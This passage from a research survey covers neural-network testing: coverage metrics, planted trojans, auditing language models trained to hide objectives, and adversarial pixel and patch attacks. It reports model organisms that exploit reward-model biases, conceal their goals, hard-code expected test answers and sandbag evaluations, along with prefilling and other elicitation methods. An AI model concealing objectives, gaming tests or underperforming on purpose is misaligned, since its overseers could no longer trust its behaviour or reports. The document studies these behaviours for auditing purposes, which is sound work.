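It is still unclear whether coverage helps testers find different faults. An attack's success rate counts failing images, so a hundred images that exploit the same weakness count as a hundred defects. In ordinary software, two failures come from the same fault if one repair fixes both, and retraining is a rough equivalent of repair for networks. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) finds coverage-driven methods less effective than gradient-based ones, but reports that retraining with gradient-based methods doesn't repair the defects that coverage-driven methods uncover. This is some of the better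 evidence for neuron coverage because it suggests that the two kinds of search find different faults, though it doesn't show that the coverage score is the reason.

### A larger unit than the neuron

Harel-Canada and colleagues also doubt that neurons are the right thing to count, since the neurons in a layer work together. In *Abstraction and Symbolic Execution of Deep Neural Networks*, Berthier, Alshareef and colleagues (2021) call neurons the smallest syntactic units of a network and features the smallest semantic ones. Neurons and features are comparable to letters and words, since one sentence can use every letter of the alphabet and still contain only a few words.

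A coverage score can easily lose useful properties when it is extended to a larger unit. Neural Coverage (NLC), which Yuan and colleagues introduced in 2023, measures how much the neurons in a layer vary and how they vary together. *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding tests can lower this score. If two tests give a neuron the values 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with the values 5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5.

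Yuan and colleagues dealt with this by ignoring tests that don't raise the score. The score then depends on the order of the tests. If 5 and −5 come first, all four tests count and the score is 62.5, but if 10 and −10 come first, the other two are ignored and the score is 100. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, changing the order lowered the score by up to 10.42%. They argue that a coverage score should never fall when tests are added, should not depend on their order, and should have a known maximum so that testers can tell how much remains to be covered.

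Kim and colleagues also criticize Yuan and colleagues for evaluating NLC by checking whether it ranked more diverse test sets higher. Diversity isn't the same as coverage, because a thousand varied photographs could all leave the same part of a network unused.

### From relevance scores to paths

In 2020, Gerasimou and colleagues proposed importance-driven coverage, which uses attribution to decide which neurons to count. According to *NPC* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2022), the method selects the most important neurons in one layer, clusters their activation values on the training data, and uses those clusters to measure coverage.

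Xie and colleagues extended the idea to every layer. Their criterion, neuron path coverage, starts with an attribution method called layer-wise relevance propagation. This method divides the predicted label's score among the neurons of the last hidden layer according to their contributions, then divides each neuron's share among the neurons that feed it, and so on back to the input. The shares, called relevances, add up to the score at every layer.

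The next step keeps only the most relevant neurons. Suppose the score for "dog" is 10, and the four neurons in a layer have relevances 6, 3, 2 and −1. With a cut-off of 80%, the method selects neurons from most to least relevant until their total exceeds 8. The first two total 9, so they are the critical neurons. The critical neurons of all the layers together form the input's critical decision path. A path is a list of neurons, like the activation patterns that Gopinath and colleagues used as specifications, but attribution selects the neurons and no verifier has proved anything about them.

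Each training image has its own path, so Xie and colleagues group the paths for each label into a few clusters and merge each cluster into one abstract path. They keep a neuron in the abstract path if it is critical for a large enough share of the cluster's images. For example, a neuron that is critical for eight images out of ten meets a threshold of 0.7 but not 0.9.

To score a test set, they compare each test's path with every abstract path for the label that the network predicts. At each layer they measure how far the two paths overlap, using the Jaccard index. They split the range from 0 to 1 into 200 buckets and record which bucket the result falls into. Coverage is the number of buckets that the tests have reached, divided by

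labels × clusters per label × layers × 200.

Adding a test can't lower this score, and the order of the tests doesn't matter. But the score is narrower than its name suggests, because it counts the different distances between the tests and the learned paths rather than the different paths the tests use. Suppose an abstract path contains neurons 1 to 4 in some layer, one test has the critical neurons 1 and 2, and another has 3 and 4. Both have a Jaccard index of 2/4, so they land in the same bucket, and the second test adds nothing there even though they share no critical neuron. A second version compares activation values along the path instead of lists of neurons, but it also puts distances into buckets.

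The paths seem to capture the neurons that matter most to a prediction. In a VGG16 network trained on CIFAR-10, a path contained about 18% of the neurons in each layer. Setting those neurons to zero changed the prediction on every training image, while setting the rest to zero changed it on only 0.1%. The paths of two images with the same label overlapped by 67% on average, compared with 32% for images with different labels. The evidence was weaker for an ImageNet classifier, where the paths contained 41% of the neurons and setting the rest to zero still changed 12.5% of predictions.

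### What path coverage goes with

Xie and colleagues compared path coverage with six other criteria, including neuron coverage and their own reimplementation of importance-driven coverage. In one experiment, they started with 1,000 test images and replaced between 1% and 10% of them with images the network misclassified or with adversarial examples made by PGD. As the number of errors increased, both versions of path coverage generally rose, and more steadily than the other criteria. Importance-driven coverage was less steady in several cases, including for both kinds of error on one network.

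The plots don't show how much coverage rose, because Xie and colleagues rescaled each criterion's changes by their own range. A rise from 20% to 21% could look the same as one from 20% to 40%. The experiment shows that coverage tends to rise when somebody adds known errors, but a tester needs to know whether choosing tests for their coverage will reveal unknown ones. Xie and colleagues didn't generate tests with their criterion. They also didn't count distinct faults, so a hundred errors with one cause could have raised the score as much as a hundred unrelated ones.

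A second experiment tested whether coverage correlates with an even spread of predicted labels, using hundreds of test sets made with Harel-Canada and colleagues' tool. For the version based on lists of neurons, the correlation averaged 0.61 for sets of 100 images and 0.87 for sets of 500. For importance-driven coverage it averaged 0.30 and 0.23, and for neuron coverage it was close to zero. Xie and colleagues report averages of 0.601 and 0.893 for the version based on activation values, but their results for the four individual networks average only about 0.30 and 0.49.

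The strong correlations follow partly from how path coverage is defined. It has separate buckets for each predicted label, so if there are ten labels and the network gives every test the same one, the tests can reach at most a tenth of the buckets. A tester who only wants an even spread of labels can count the labels without computing any relevances.

Path coverage should also have to outperform criteria that ignore the network's internals. Input domain coverage, for example, uses a separate model to compress images into a few features, then counts how many combinations of those features the tests include. Kim and colleagues describe its correlation with fault detection as strong. Xie and colleagues did not include input domain coverage in their comparison.

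### Hidden features and causal links

Berthier and colleagues tried to count features directly. They ran the training data through a network, recorded the activations at each layer, and reduced them to a few features with a standard statistical method, such as principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the activations vary most. They then divided each feature's range into intervals.

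The features become the nodes of a Bayesian network, a diagram with a table of probabilities at each node. For example, a table might give a 5% probability that a feature is low when one feature in the previous layer is high and another is low. Berthier and colleagues define coverage over this smaller model, so testers try to exercise features instead of neurons. They also adapt concolic testing, which combines actual runs with symbolic reasoning, to produce inputs that reach features the tests have missed.

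They present this as an improvement on earlier coverage metrics and an earlier neuron-based concolic method, arguing that a smaller model makes it easier to generate relevant tests. That is plausible, but reaching more features doesn't mean finding more distinct faults.

A smaller model can also cause testers to miss a fault. Suppose two neurons, u and v, almost always have equal values on the training data. Their average describes them well, so a tester might use it as the only feature and split it into two intervals, one below 0.5 and one above. The tests (0.3, 0.3) and (0.8, 0.8) cover both intervals. If the network fails at u = 1 and v = 0.1, the average is 0.55, which is in the upper interval, so this case counts as already covered. Principal component analysis could recover the difference between u and v as a second feature, but that feature hardly varies in the training data and would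 be among the first dropped.

Causal coverage, a criterion from 2023, uses tests of statistical independence to identify causal relationships between neurons, according to Kim and colleagues. This seems indirect, because researchers can change any neuron and observe the effect on the others. The tests also depend on the sample, so they may miss a relationship that matters only on rare inputs.

It is still unclear whether coverage of any kind helps testers. In *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025) reviewed 89 papers from 2017 to April 2025. They say the field rests on the assumption that exploring more of a network's behaviour makes errors more likely to appear, and they list how structural coverage relates to the aims of testing among the open challenges.

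### Features from sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) offer another way to choose what a coverage criterion counts, and they work on language models. *Less is Enough* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines feature activation coverage, which compares a dataset with a large reference collection of text for the same task. A language model first classifies SAE features as relevant or irrelevant to the task. Coverage is the share of relevant features active anywhere in the reference collection that are also active anywhere in the dataset. If 200 relevant features are active in the collection and 150 of those are also active in the dataset, coverage is 75%.

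The other 50 features show what is missing. For each one, Li and colleagues have a language model write examples from a description of the feature. They pick one example that activates the feature strongly and one that activates it weakly, show the pair to the language model, and ask for more examples. They keep those that activate the feature strongly enough.

They use the results as training data rather than as tests. Coverage had a 0.95 correlation with performance after training. On a benchmark for following instructions, training on 2,000 of their examples gave results comparable to training on 300,000 from an earlier method. This is a much stronger result than any of the correlations between neuron coverage and failures, but it concerns training rather than testing. Text that expresses a feature can teach a model something, but it reveals a failure only if the model handles it badly.

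A tester could apply the same formula to a set of test prompts, with real users' requests as the reference collection. The missing features might well suggest useful prompts. The percentage would be harder to interpret, because the denominator excludes any feature that never appears in the reference collection. If a secret password activated such a feature and made the model misbehave, a test set without the password could still score 100%. Features can also fail to activate on text very similar to what normally activates them, so some of the gaps might not be real.

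### The missing check

Li and colleagues could check their coverage score independently of the SAE by training models on the data and measuring their performance on benchmarks. If the SAE's features had been meaningless, the benchmark results would probably have shown it. Testers rarely have an equivalent check, because they don't know how many faults a network contains.

A coverage score can look reasonable even when the explanation behind it is wrong. If someone replaced the critical neurons in path coverage with randomly chosen ones, the software would still form clusters, merge them into abstract paths and report a percentage. Test sets with several predicted labels could still reach more buckets than those with only one. Comparing the real criterion with this random version would show how much the explanation contributes, but Xie and colleagues did not include such a baseline.

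Planting faults would be a more direct check. Researchers could train networks to mislabel images with particular marks, each mark causing a separate fault, and see whether test sets with high coverage reveal more of these faults than random sets of the same size. This would count distinct faults, which the attack success rates don't. A good result would justify using the criterion to choose tests, but it wouldn't justify ending the testing of a new network once it reaches a particular score.

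## Finding failures by inspecting features

Planted faults would be a good test of coverage criteria. Researchers already use them to test tools for a more direct approach, in which an engineer finds out what a network relies on, then builds inputs on which that reliance gives a wrong answer.

In a well-known case from 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues applied layer-wise relevance propagation, the attribution method behind path coverage, to a classifier that was good at recognising horses. Much of the relevance fell on a line of text naming the picture's source, which appeared on many of the horse photographs in the dataset. When they pasted the text onto a picture of a car, the classifier labelled it a horse. They called the classifier a Clever Hans predictor, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language.

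Attribution only suggested the failure here, and running the classifier on the altered car confirmed it. A tester could also have found the cue without attribution, by covering one part of each photograph at a time and checking whether the classifier's answer changed, or by looking through the horse photographs.

Discoveries like this seem fairly rare. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) notes that interpretability tools have uncovered comparatively few previously unknown bugs. One reason it gives is that many of the tools need a dataset. An attribution map, for example, can highlight a misleading cue only in an image the engineer already has.

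### Trojans in an image classifier

To measure how much such tools help, Casper and colleagues planted 12 trojans in ResNet50, an image classifier with 1,000 labels. A trojan is a fault that makes a network give a chosen wrong label when a particular trigger is present. For each trigger that was a patch or style, they added it to about one training image in 3,000 and changed the label. For triggers that were natural objects, they relabelled images that already contained the object.

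| Type of trojan | Example | How often the trigger works |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | A smiley pasted onto any image makes it a "bullfrog" | 92–98% |
| Style | Giving any image the texture of elephant skin makes it "ice cream" | 82–100% |
| Natural object | A fork anywhere in an image makes it a "cicada" | 31–43% |

Half of the patch and style trojans work on only one kind of image. For instance, a green star makes the network classify a wallet as an orangutan.

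Casper and colleagues tested 16 attribution tools on a much easier task than a real search. They gave each tool images that already contained the patch and measured how closely its map matched the patch's position. For comparison, they used an edge detector, which marks the outlines in a picture without using the network. Only six of the tools beat the edge detector on average, and only one, occlusion, beat it consistently.

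Occlusion covers one region of the image at a time and records how the score changes, so it needs only the network's outputs. This is true of five of the six tools that beat the edge detector on average. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which uses the network's weights and activations, was not among the six. The measure may slightly underrate accurate maps. If the network recognises the smiley by its eyes alone, an accurate map will highlight the eyes and be penalised for missing the rest of the patch.

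Feature synthesis tools don't need an image that contains the trigger. Most build a picture from scratch, adjusting it until the network responds strongly. Casper and colleagues tested seven existing tools and two of their own by asking 1,000 people to look at the resulting pictures and pick the true trigger from eight options. A separate group of 100 people judged each tool, and a tenth group saw the pictures from all nine. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

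None of the four best tools got people above 50% on average. If everyone who didn't recognise a trigger guessed, a score of 50% would mean that about 43% recognised it. Three tools showed no convincing sign of success, and no tool helped people identify the style trojans. People who saw all nine sets of pictures scored highest, but their lead wasn't statistically significant.

Even these scores probably overstate how well the tools work. Each tool started from the label that the trojan produced, and most also used the kind of image that the trojan worked on. An engineer with an unfamiliar network would have to try 1,000 labels and wouldn't have a list of eight possible triggers. Casper and colleagues add that networks tend to learn trojans as unusually strong associations, which may make trojans easier to find than real bugs.

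The most helpful tools also drew little on the study of individual features. Pictures that strongly activated neurons inside the network were less useful than pictures that activated the output for the trojan's label. Three of the four best tools came from work on adversarial attacks. The benchmark didn't include a method that searched for triggers using only the classifier's outputs. Such a method could paste thousands of ordinary pictures onto photographs and record which ones changed the label, and it might have found the smiley or the fork as well.

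### A hidden objective in a language model

Researchers can train a language model to pursue a goal and conceal it. Marks and colleagues did this in 2025 with invented documents describing 52 biases in reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training. One of the claims was that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate, even where chocolate is inappropriate. The language model learned to act on these biases, and further training taught it to hide that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing it had a hidden objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams detected the objective.

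That count doesn't show which tools the teams needed. The training data for the study's SAE included the invented documents, an advantage other auditors might lack. Two black-box methods also sometimes exposed the secret. Information about the biases appeared in 1.2% of samples when the model wrote the user's side of a conversation, and in 11.4% when it continued a third-person description of an assistant. At the higher rate, ten samples have about a 70% chance of including at least one that reveals something about the biases.

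In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Their version was harder to catch, and both black-box methods almost always failed. One of their prompts mentioned an assistant that puts chocolate in recipes inappropriately, so its writer must already have known of a symptom.

They then tried a standard SAE that had not been trained on the invented documents, and examined the 20 features most active at the marker that opens the model's turn. One fired wherever the model acted on a bias, such as by adding needless decimals, recommending a film or urging the user to vote. It also fired on the invented documents, which suggests that the model had linked these habits to what it had learned about reward models.

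The researchers did not run a blind audit and are unsure whether the feature would have helped in one. In the original Llama model, the feature responds mainly to chemistry and technology, so an auditor who looked up its usual meaning might well have ignored it. The researchers also found the feature using prompts from the data used to train the model to exploit the biases, which an outside auditor wouldn't normally have. The odd habits were visible in the model's answers.

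Token scores can reveal much of the same information. *Diff Mining* (2026) describes a method that finds tokens whose scores differ between a fine-tuned model and the original. On a model with the 52 biases, these tokens included "chocolate", "Kotlin" (a programming language that is the subject of one bias) and "AI", the theme that all the biases share. The method needs the original model and its token scores, which is more than a chat window provides, but it doesn't need activations. However, the researchers matched the tokens to biases they already knew. An auditor who didn't know the biases would have had to work out what "chocolate" meant.

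*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an automated auditor that solved the same game in only 13% of runs, using chat, data analysis and interpretability tools. The auditor tended to fixate on its early ideas, and combining the findings of many parallel runs raised the success rate to 42%. Because the auditor had all of these tools, neither figure shows how much interpretability contributed.

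### Comparing tools on many models

Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 models for AuditBench because a single model is a weak basis for comparing tools. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. They planted each behaviour in some models by training on conversations that demonstrate it, and in others by training on documents that describe it. They then used one of two methods to train each model not to confess to its behaviour.

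The auditor, an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigates a target model and then makes ten guesses. A run succeeds if any guess is right. With chat alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best additions were black-box tools in which a second language model writes many varied prompts. Success rose to 58.0% when the target model continued raw text, 53.2% when it wrote the user's next message, and 51.6% when it continued an answer whose opening words the tool supplied, a technique called prefilling.

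Tools that read or alter activations were less useful. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. They made little difference on models that had learned from conversations, and with the stronger training against confession they did 3 to 4 points worse than chat alone. SAEs helped little on any type of model.

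One tool considerably reduced the overall success rate, to 22.3%. It steered the target model by adding an honesty-related direction to its activations. The steered models often generated confessions to faults they didn't have. An agent can check a confession by questioning the unsteered model, but checking false ones takes time away from other work.

The SAE had one clear success, on a model that was sceptical of proposals to regulate AI. The agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and 8 of 16 with the SAE. Features about AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about policy. With generated prompts, the agent identified the same behaviour in 15 of 16 runs using prefilling and 15 of 16 using raw text completion. The model was one of 12 that Sheshadri and colleagues had used to develop their tools, so all the figures may be somewhat optimistic.

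No white-box tool helped with the model that praised researchers from Anthropic. The SAE tool may have failed partly because it read activations from 50 generic prompts. If nothing in those prompts suggested a researcher from Anthropic, the relevant features were unlikely to be active. But when the target wrote the user's side of the conversation, it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

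The comparison doesn't isolate the value of access to activations, because the best black-box tools used varied prompts written by a second model, while the SAE used the same generic prompts each time. The agent also failed to use some of the evidence it received. On a model that cheated at programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code, the SAE showed features for competitive programming, but the agent asked only general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable agent, or an SAE applied to better prompts, might narrow the gap.

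All of these tools are more useful for finding a problem than for ruling one out. Suppose half of all models had a hidden problem, and an audit caught 58% of those and never raised a false alarm. A model that passed would still have about a 30% chance of having a hidden problem.

### Secrets that a model uses but won't state

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, also found that black-box tools did best. They trained three kinds of model to use a secret without revealing it. The first gave hints about a secret word, the second followed coded instructions, and the third answered as though it knew the user's gender. A smaller language model then tried to guess the secret from an exchange and a tool's output.

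On ordinary prompts, SAEs usually improved the guesses, and so did the logit lens, which translates a middle layer's activations into likely next tokens. Both tools gave mostly useless or misleading information when applied before the models learned their secrets, which is good evidence that the tools were detecting the secrets themselves.

When the auditor asked for the secret directly, SAEs and the logit lens still helped, but less than prefilling an opening such as "My secret is" or having the model write the user's turn. These two methods revealed the coded instruction and the user's gender more than 90% of the time. A model must represent a secret to use it, but it can refuse a direct question without using the secret, and then there may be nothing in the activations to find. Almost nothing revealed the secret word when the auditor asked for it directly.

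Planted secrets can also make activations seem more revealing than they would be in practice. In an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues hadn't mixed unrelated conversations into the training data for two kinds of model. This biased the activations towards the secret and made the white-box tools look unrealistically effective on the secret-word models. AuditBench may have a similar problem, since training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small, fairly readable part of its representations.

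### When outputs may not be enough

The case for reading activations is strongest when a model behaves differently because somebody is testing it. One example is sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test of ability. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a blind audit of ten models in which black-box access was not enough to identify the ones that were sandbagging. SAEs showed promise, but the researchers tried them only after the audit, when they knew which models were sandbagging. They warn that this result isn't strong evidence that SAEs would have helped the auditors succeed.

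The UK's AI Security Institute found SAEs useful for identifying sandbagging but also fragile and easily confused. Training a model further on the test tasks was effective at removing sandbagging but less so at detecting it, and it requires access that outside testers don't always have. Barez and colleagues are unsure whether current interpretability methods are adequate for the important failures that behavioural tests miss.

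*White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) tests for bias by altering a model's internal representation of a concept and checking whether the predictions change. This often revealed substantial bias where a black-box test, which uses only inputs and outputs, showed little. A different black-box test then confirmed the risk, so the bias could have been found from outputs alone, but only with the right test.

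That confirmation matters because altering activations can produce behaviour that the unaltered model never shows. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) explain how in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a critical survey from October. Suppose a layer has two activations, u and v, and the output equals v. Activation u is 1 when a concept is present and 0 otherwise, while v is always 0, so the concept has no effect on the output. A researcher takes an input without the concept, where (u, v) is (0, 0), and replaces its component along the diagonal u = v with the one from an input with the concept, where (u, v) is (1, 0). The activations become (0.5, 0.5), and the output rises from 0 to 0.5 through a route that the model doesn't normally use.

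Tools that help find planted faults may not help explain ordinary behaviour. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes a test in which an agent reads a transcript and predicts whether a proposed change would have altered the model's behaviour. Some agents could also query the model's activations up to five times, using one of three tools that had helped in earlier audits of fine-tuned models. Agents did no better with any of these tools than with the transcript alone.

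A cleaner comparison would give auditors the same flawed models with and without access to internals. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026) comes close. GPT-6 Astra looks for planted flaws in clinical models by querying them, and in a side experiment it also has the weights of two neural networks. But those two networks have no planted flaws, so the experiment can't show whether having the weights helps to find one.

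### Sparse autoencoders against simpler methods

SAEs have also performed worse than simpler methods on tasks where the researcher knows in advance what to look for. One such task is steering a model to answer in a chosen language. The simple method averages the model's activations on text in that language, subtracts the average on other text, and adds a multiple of the difference to the activations while the model writes. The SAE version uses differences between features instead.

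Lamsiyah and colleagues reanalysed results in which the simple method scored 84.5 and the SAE version 42.3 on a measure that combines using the right language with giving a relevant answer. They caution that the two methods' best settings used different layers, so the gap may not be entirely due to the SAE.

The choice of baseline also affects results on classification, where researchers train a small classifier to detect a property from a model's activations. Some favourable results for SAEs came from comparisons with a classifier that saw only the last token's activations. The survey reports that the advantage of comparable SAE classifiers shrank when another study let the ordinary classifier combine activations across all tokens, so much of the apparent advantage could have come from the weaker baseline. The survey doesn't attribute all the disagreement between studies to the baseline.

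Neither task involves looking for an unknown failure. A researcher who can collect examples of a property can compute an average or train a classifier directly. An SAE offers many candidate features before anyone has decided what to look for, and Lamsiyah and colleagues accept that this can help with exploration. AuditBench is a more relevant test of that advantage, and SAEs didn't do well on it.

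Researchers can also use an SAE for exploration without reading the tested model's activations. *BEHAVIORBOX* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) looks for kinds of text that one language model predicts better than another. It represents each word in context by 768 numbers from a separate model, plus the probabilities that the two tested models gave that word. An SAE trained on these representations finds features, and another language model suggests a description for each group of words that strongly activates a feature.

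On about 80 million words, they found differences as specific as the "were" in "if you were". They also found differences in formatting and syntax between models that predicted the whole sample about equally well. These differences suggest useful tests, and finding them required only the tested models' output probabilities.

Tjuatja and Neubig judged the results mainly by inspection, and didn't check whether a simpler method would find as many real weaknesses. They also chose and measured the differences on the same words. The SAE's input included both models' probabilities, so the SAE could group words partly because one model happened to do better on them. Comparing the two models' predictions on new sentences containing "if you were" would show whether that difference is real.

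## Choosing what to perturb in attacks on image classifiers

An attacker starts with an image that a classifier labels correctly and must choose which parts to change so that the label changes too. The attacks that Huang and colleagues cited began by ranking the pixels. Later attackers worked with objects and words instead.

### Ranking pixels

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, rank pixels by how much they help the network reach a chosen wrong label, t. Let a_i be the rate at which the network's output for t rises as pixel i gets brighter, and let b_i be the sum of the same rates for all the other labels. The pixel's saliency is

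S_i = a_i · |b_i| if a_i ≥ 0 and b_i ≤ 0, and 0 otherwise.

A pixel therefore counts only if brightening it helps the target label and doesn't help the others taken together. Very few pixels meet both conditions, so the attack adds up the rates for two pixels at a time and looks for the best pair. Here is an example with three pixels, the first two of which come from Papernot and colleagues:

| Pixels | a | b | Saliency |
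|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −6 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | −3 | 6 |
| 1 and 2 | 4.5 | −5.9 | 26.55 |
| 1 and 3 | 7 | −2.9 | 20.3 |
| 2 and 3 | 1.5 | −9 | 13.5 |

Only pixel 3 has any saliency by itself, but pixels 1 and 2 are the best pair because each offsets the other's unwanted effect. The attack sets both pixels to full brightness, recomputes the rates, and repeats until the network classifies the image as t or the attack has altered the maximum number of pixels allowed.

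Papernot and colleagues tried this on LeNet, an early network for reading digits. They took 30,000 MNIST images and aimed for each of the nine wrong labels, for a total of 270,000 attempts. When they allowed changes to at most 14.5% of the pixels, 97.10% of the attempts succeeded. The successful attempts changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32 of 784. Darkening pixels instead of brightening them worked only 64.7% of the time.

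A digit with 32 extra white pixels looks odd, but people can still read it. In one test, human participants correctly named 95% of the unaltered digits and 90% of the altered digits in which the attack had changed less than about 14% of the pixels.

### Attacks that keep the activation pattern

Gopinath, Zhang and colleagues combine a pixel ranking with a solver in *Symbolic Execution for Importance Analysis and Adversarial Generation in Neural Networks*. Symbolic execution tests ordinary programs by replacing some of their inputs with unknowns and recording the condition that each branch of the code places on them. A ReLU neuron is a simple branch, and once we fix which neurons are on, every score is a weighted sum of the pixels.

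The tool DeepCheck first ranks an image's pixels. The most successful of its three ranking methods multiplies each pixel's weight in the predicted label's score by the pixel's brightness. DeepCheck then treats one or two pixels as unknowns and uses a solver to search for values that leave every neuron on or off as before but give a different label the highest score.

Suppose the solver can change only one pixel, x, which starts at 0.8. The right label's score is 2·ReLU(x − 0.3) and the wrong label's is 5·ReLU(0.2 − x). At first the scores are 1 and 0, with the first neuron on and the second off. This pattern holds only when x is above 0.3, where the right label always scores higher. The solver therefore proves that no value of x changes the label while keeping the pattern. But at x = 0 both neurons switch, the scores become 0 and 1, and the label changes.

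Gopinath and colleagues describe a failed search as a proof that the network is robust to changes in that number of pixels. As the example shows, the proof covers only one activation pattern and the pixels the solver treated as unknowns, so it is much weaker than a proof of local robustness.

Gopinath and colleagues tested one image of each digit on an MNIST network with three hidden layers of ten neurons. In all ten images, changing a single pixel could change the label without switching any neuron on or off. A tester who measures neuron coverage with a threshold of zero would consider the altered image redundant, because it activates the same neurons as the original.

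The ranking also made these attacks faster to find. The image of a 3 had only one vulnerable pixel. DeepCheck reached it on the 21st try when it followed the ranking, and on the 346th when it scanned the image from the top left corner. Across the ten images, the ranking needed between 1 and 21 tries and the scan between 71 and 516.

The scan is a weak baseline, though, because it starts in the black border. Black pixels have a brightness of zero, so the ranking puts them behind every pixel that raises the label's score. Much of the ranking's advantage may come from leaving the border until later. If a digit covers 150 pixels and one of them is vulnerable, trying those 150 in random order takes about 75 tries on average. The ranking took fewer tries than that on every image, but the improvement is much smaller than the comparison with the scan suggests.

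A ranking matters more for two-pixel attacks because there are about 307,000 pairs to choose from. An earlier paper on DeepCheck, *Symbolic Execution for Deep Neural Networks* (2018), reports that for nine of the ten digits, one of the six pairs formed from the four top-ranked pixels was enough for an attack.

Gopinath and colleagues used a better baseline, random word choice, when they attacked a network that predicts whether film reviews are positive. Changing the prediction on a 30-word extract took an average of 6.7 replacements when they chose the highest-ranked words, compared with 14.4 when they chose words at random. However, they tested only eleven extracts, and random choice needed fewer replacements on four of them.

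### Is a gradient an explanation?

Papernot and colleagues describe their attack as based on "a precise understanding of the mapping between inputs and outputs". That understanding consists of gradients, which most attacks use anyway. Gopinath and colleagues also note that DeepCheck's weights are exactly the gradients of the scores. A gradient-based ranking identifies the pixels to change in one image, but it doesn't show what the network has learned about digits in general.

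Some evidence suggested that the saliency map captured more than this. When Papernot and colleagues ran their attack on a completely black image, the pixels it turned white formed a recognisable digit for the targets 0, 2, 3 and 5. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) repeated the experiment with a stronger attack and none of the digits were recognisable, so the network evidently didn't need those shapes to give those labels.

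Carlini and Wagner's attack works in the opposite direction, starting with every pixel free to change. It uses ordinary gradient optimisation to find a small alteration that produces the target label. It then permanently restores the pixel whose change contributed least and optimises again, stopping when changes to the remaining pixels can no longer produce the label. This attack also ranks pixels, but by what they contributed to an attack that has already worked, so it needs no explanation of the network in advance.

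On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner's attack changed 16 pixels on average, while two versions of the saliency attack changed 45 and 56. All three always succeeded when the target label was chosen at random. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with 1,000 labels, the saliency attack couldn't run because each image consisted of 268,203 numbers, which made about 36 billion pairs to compare at every step. Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded every time and changed 410 of those numbers on average, or about 0.15%. On the smaller datasets, it took 2 to 10 times as long as an optimised version of the saliency attack.

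Some of the gap on MNIST may come from the details of the saliency attack. *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack* (Wiyatno and Xu, 2018) lets the attack consider every label, and both brightening and darkening pixels, at each step. This version fooled an MNIST network on every image and changed about 15 pixels on average. But it only had to produce some wrong label, which is easier than producing a chosen one. When Carlini and Wagner counted only the easiest target for each image, their attack needed 8.5 pixels on average.

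Wiyatno and Xu also give an example of a misleading ranking. Defensive distillation is a training method that pushes a network's probabilities extremely close to 0 or 1, which makes their gradients almost vanish. A saliency attack that used these gradients fooled a distilled MNIST network on 0.1% of images, but the attack succeeded on every image when it used the gradients of the scores from which the network computes the probabilities. A developer who cited the 0.1% as evidence of robustness would have been wrong because they relied on the misleading ranking.

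### A baseball and a whale

Attackers can also look for objects that a network confuses. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) did this for InceptionV1, an ImageNet classifier. They ran a million training images through the network, recorded the activations at one random position in each, and laid them out on a flat map with similar activations close together. They divided the map into a grid and generated a picture for each cell showing the kind of image that would produce its average activations. They also used gradients to estimate which labels each cell supports.

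To compare two labels, they looked for cells that support one much more than the other. One of the cells that favoured "great white shark" over "grey whale" resembled the red stitching on a baseball. They concluded that the network was using one detector both for stitching and for a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. If so, adding a baseball to a picture of a whale should make the network more likely to label it a shark. They pasted a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, and the label changed to "great white shark". When they made the ball larger, the label became "baseball".

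Other comparisons produced similar attacks. A round, metallic feature that the network associated with steam locomotives pushed it towards "scuba diver" over "snorkel", apparently because the feature resembles an air tank. Noodles pushed it towards "wok" over "frying pan", but less strongly, and pasting noodles onto a frying pan lowered the original label's score by less. This smaller drop fits the weaker effect in the atlas, though Carter and colleagues pointed out the connection only after describing the result.

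The researchers tested ten patches, each on 1,000 images of the original label. The classifier gave about two in five images the intended label, and about half when the researchers could choose the best corner and size for the patch. As a control, they pasted in a patch of random noise to check whether the baseball worked merely by covering part of the whale.

Noise is a fairly weak control, because a classifier may react to any recognisable object differently from noise. A better test would compare the baseball with objects chosen without looking at the atlas. The ten patches also can't show how often the atlas is right. Carter and colleagues warn that some pairs of labels reveal no such patch, that some pictures in the atlas suggest patches that don't work, and that they tested only one network.

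They also say that adversarial patches, which an optimiser designs without regard to what they depict, work far more reliably. They think a different approach would probably be better for systematically finding patches like the baseball. But the atlas led them to failures they hadn't known to look for, and these failures hadn't been planted, unlike the fork in the trojan benchmark.

### Written words

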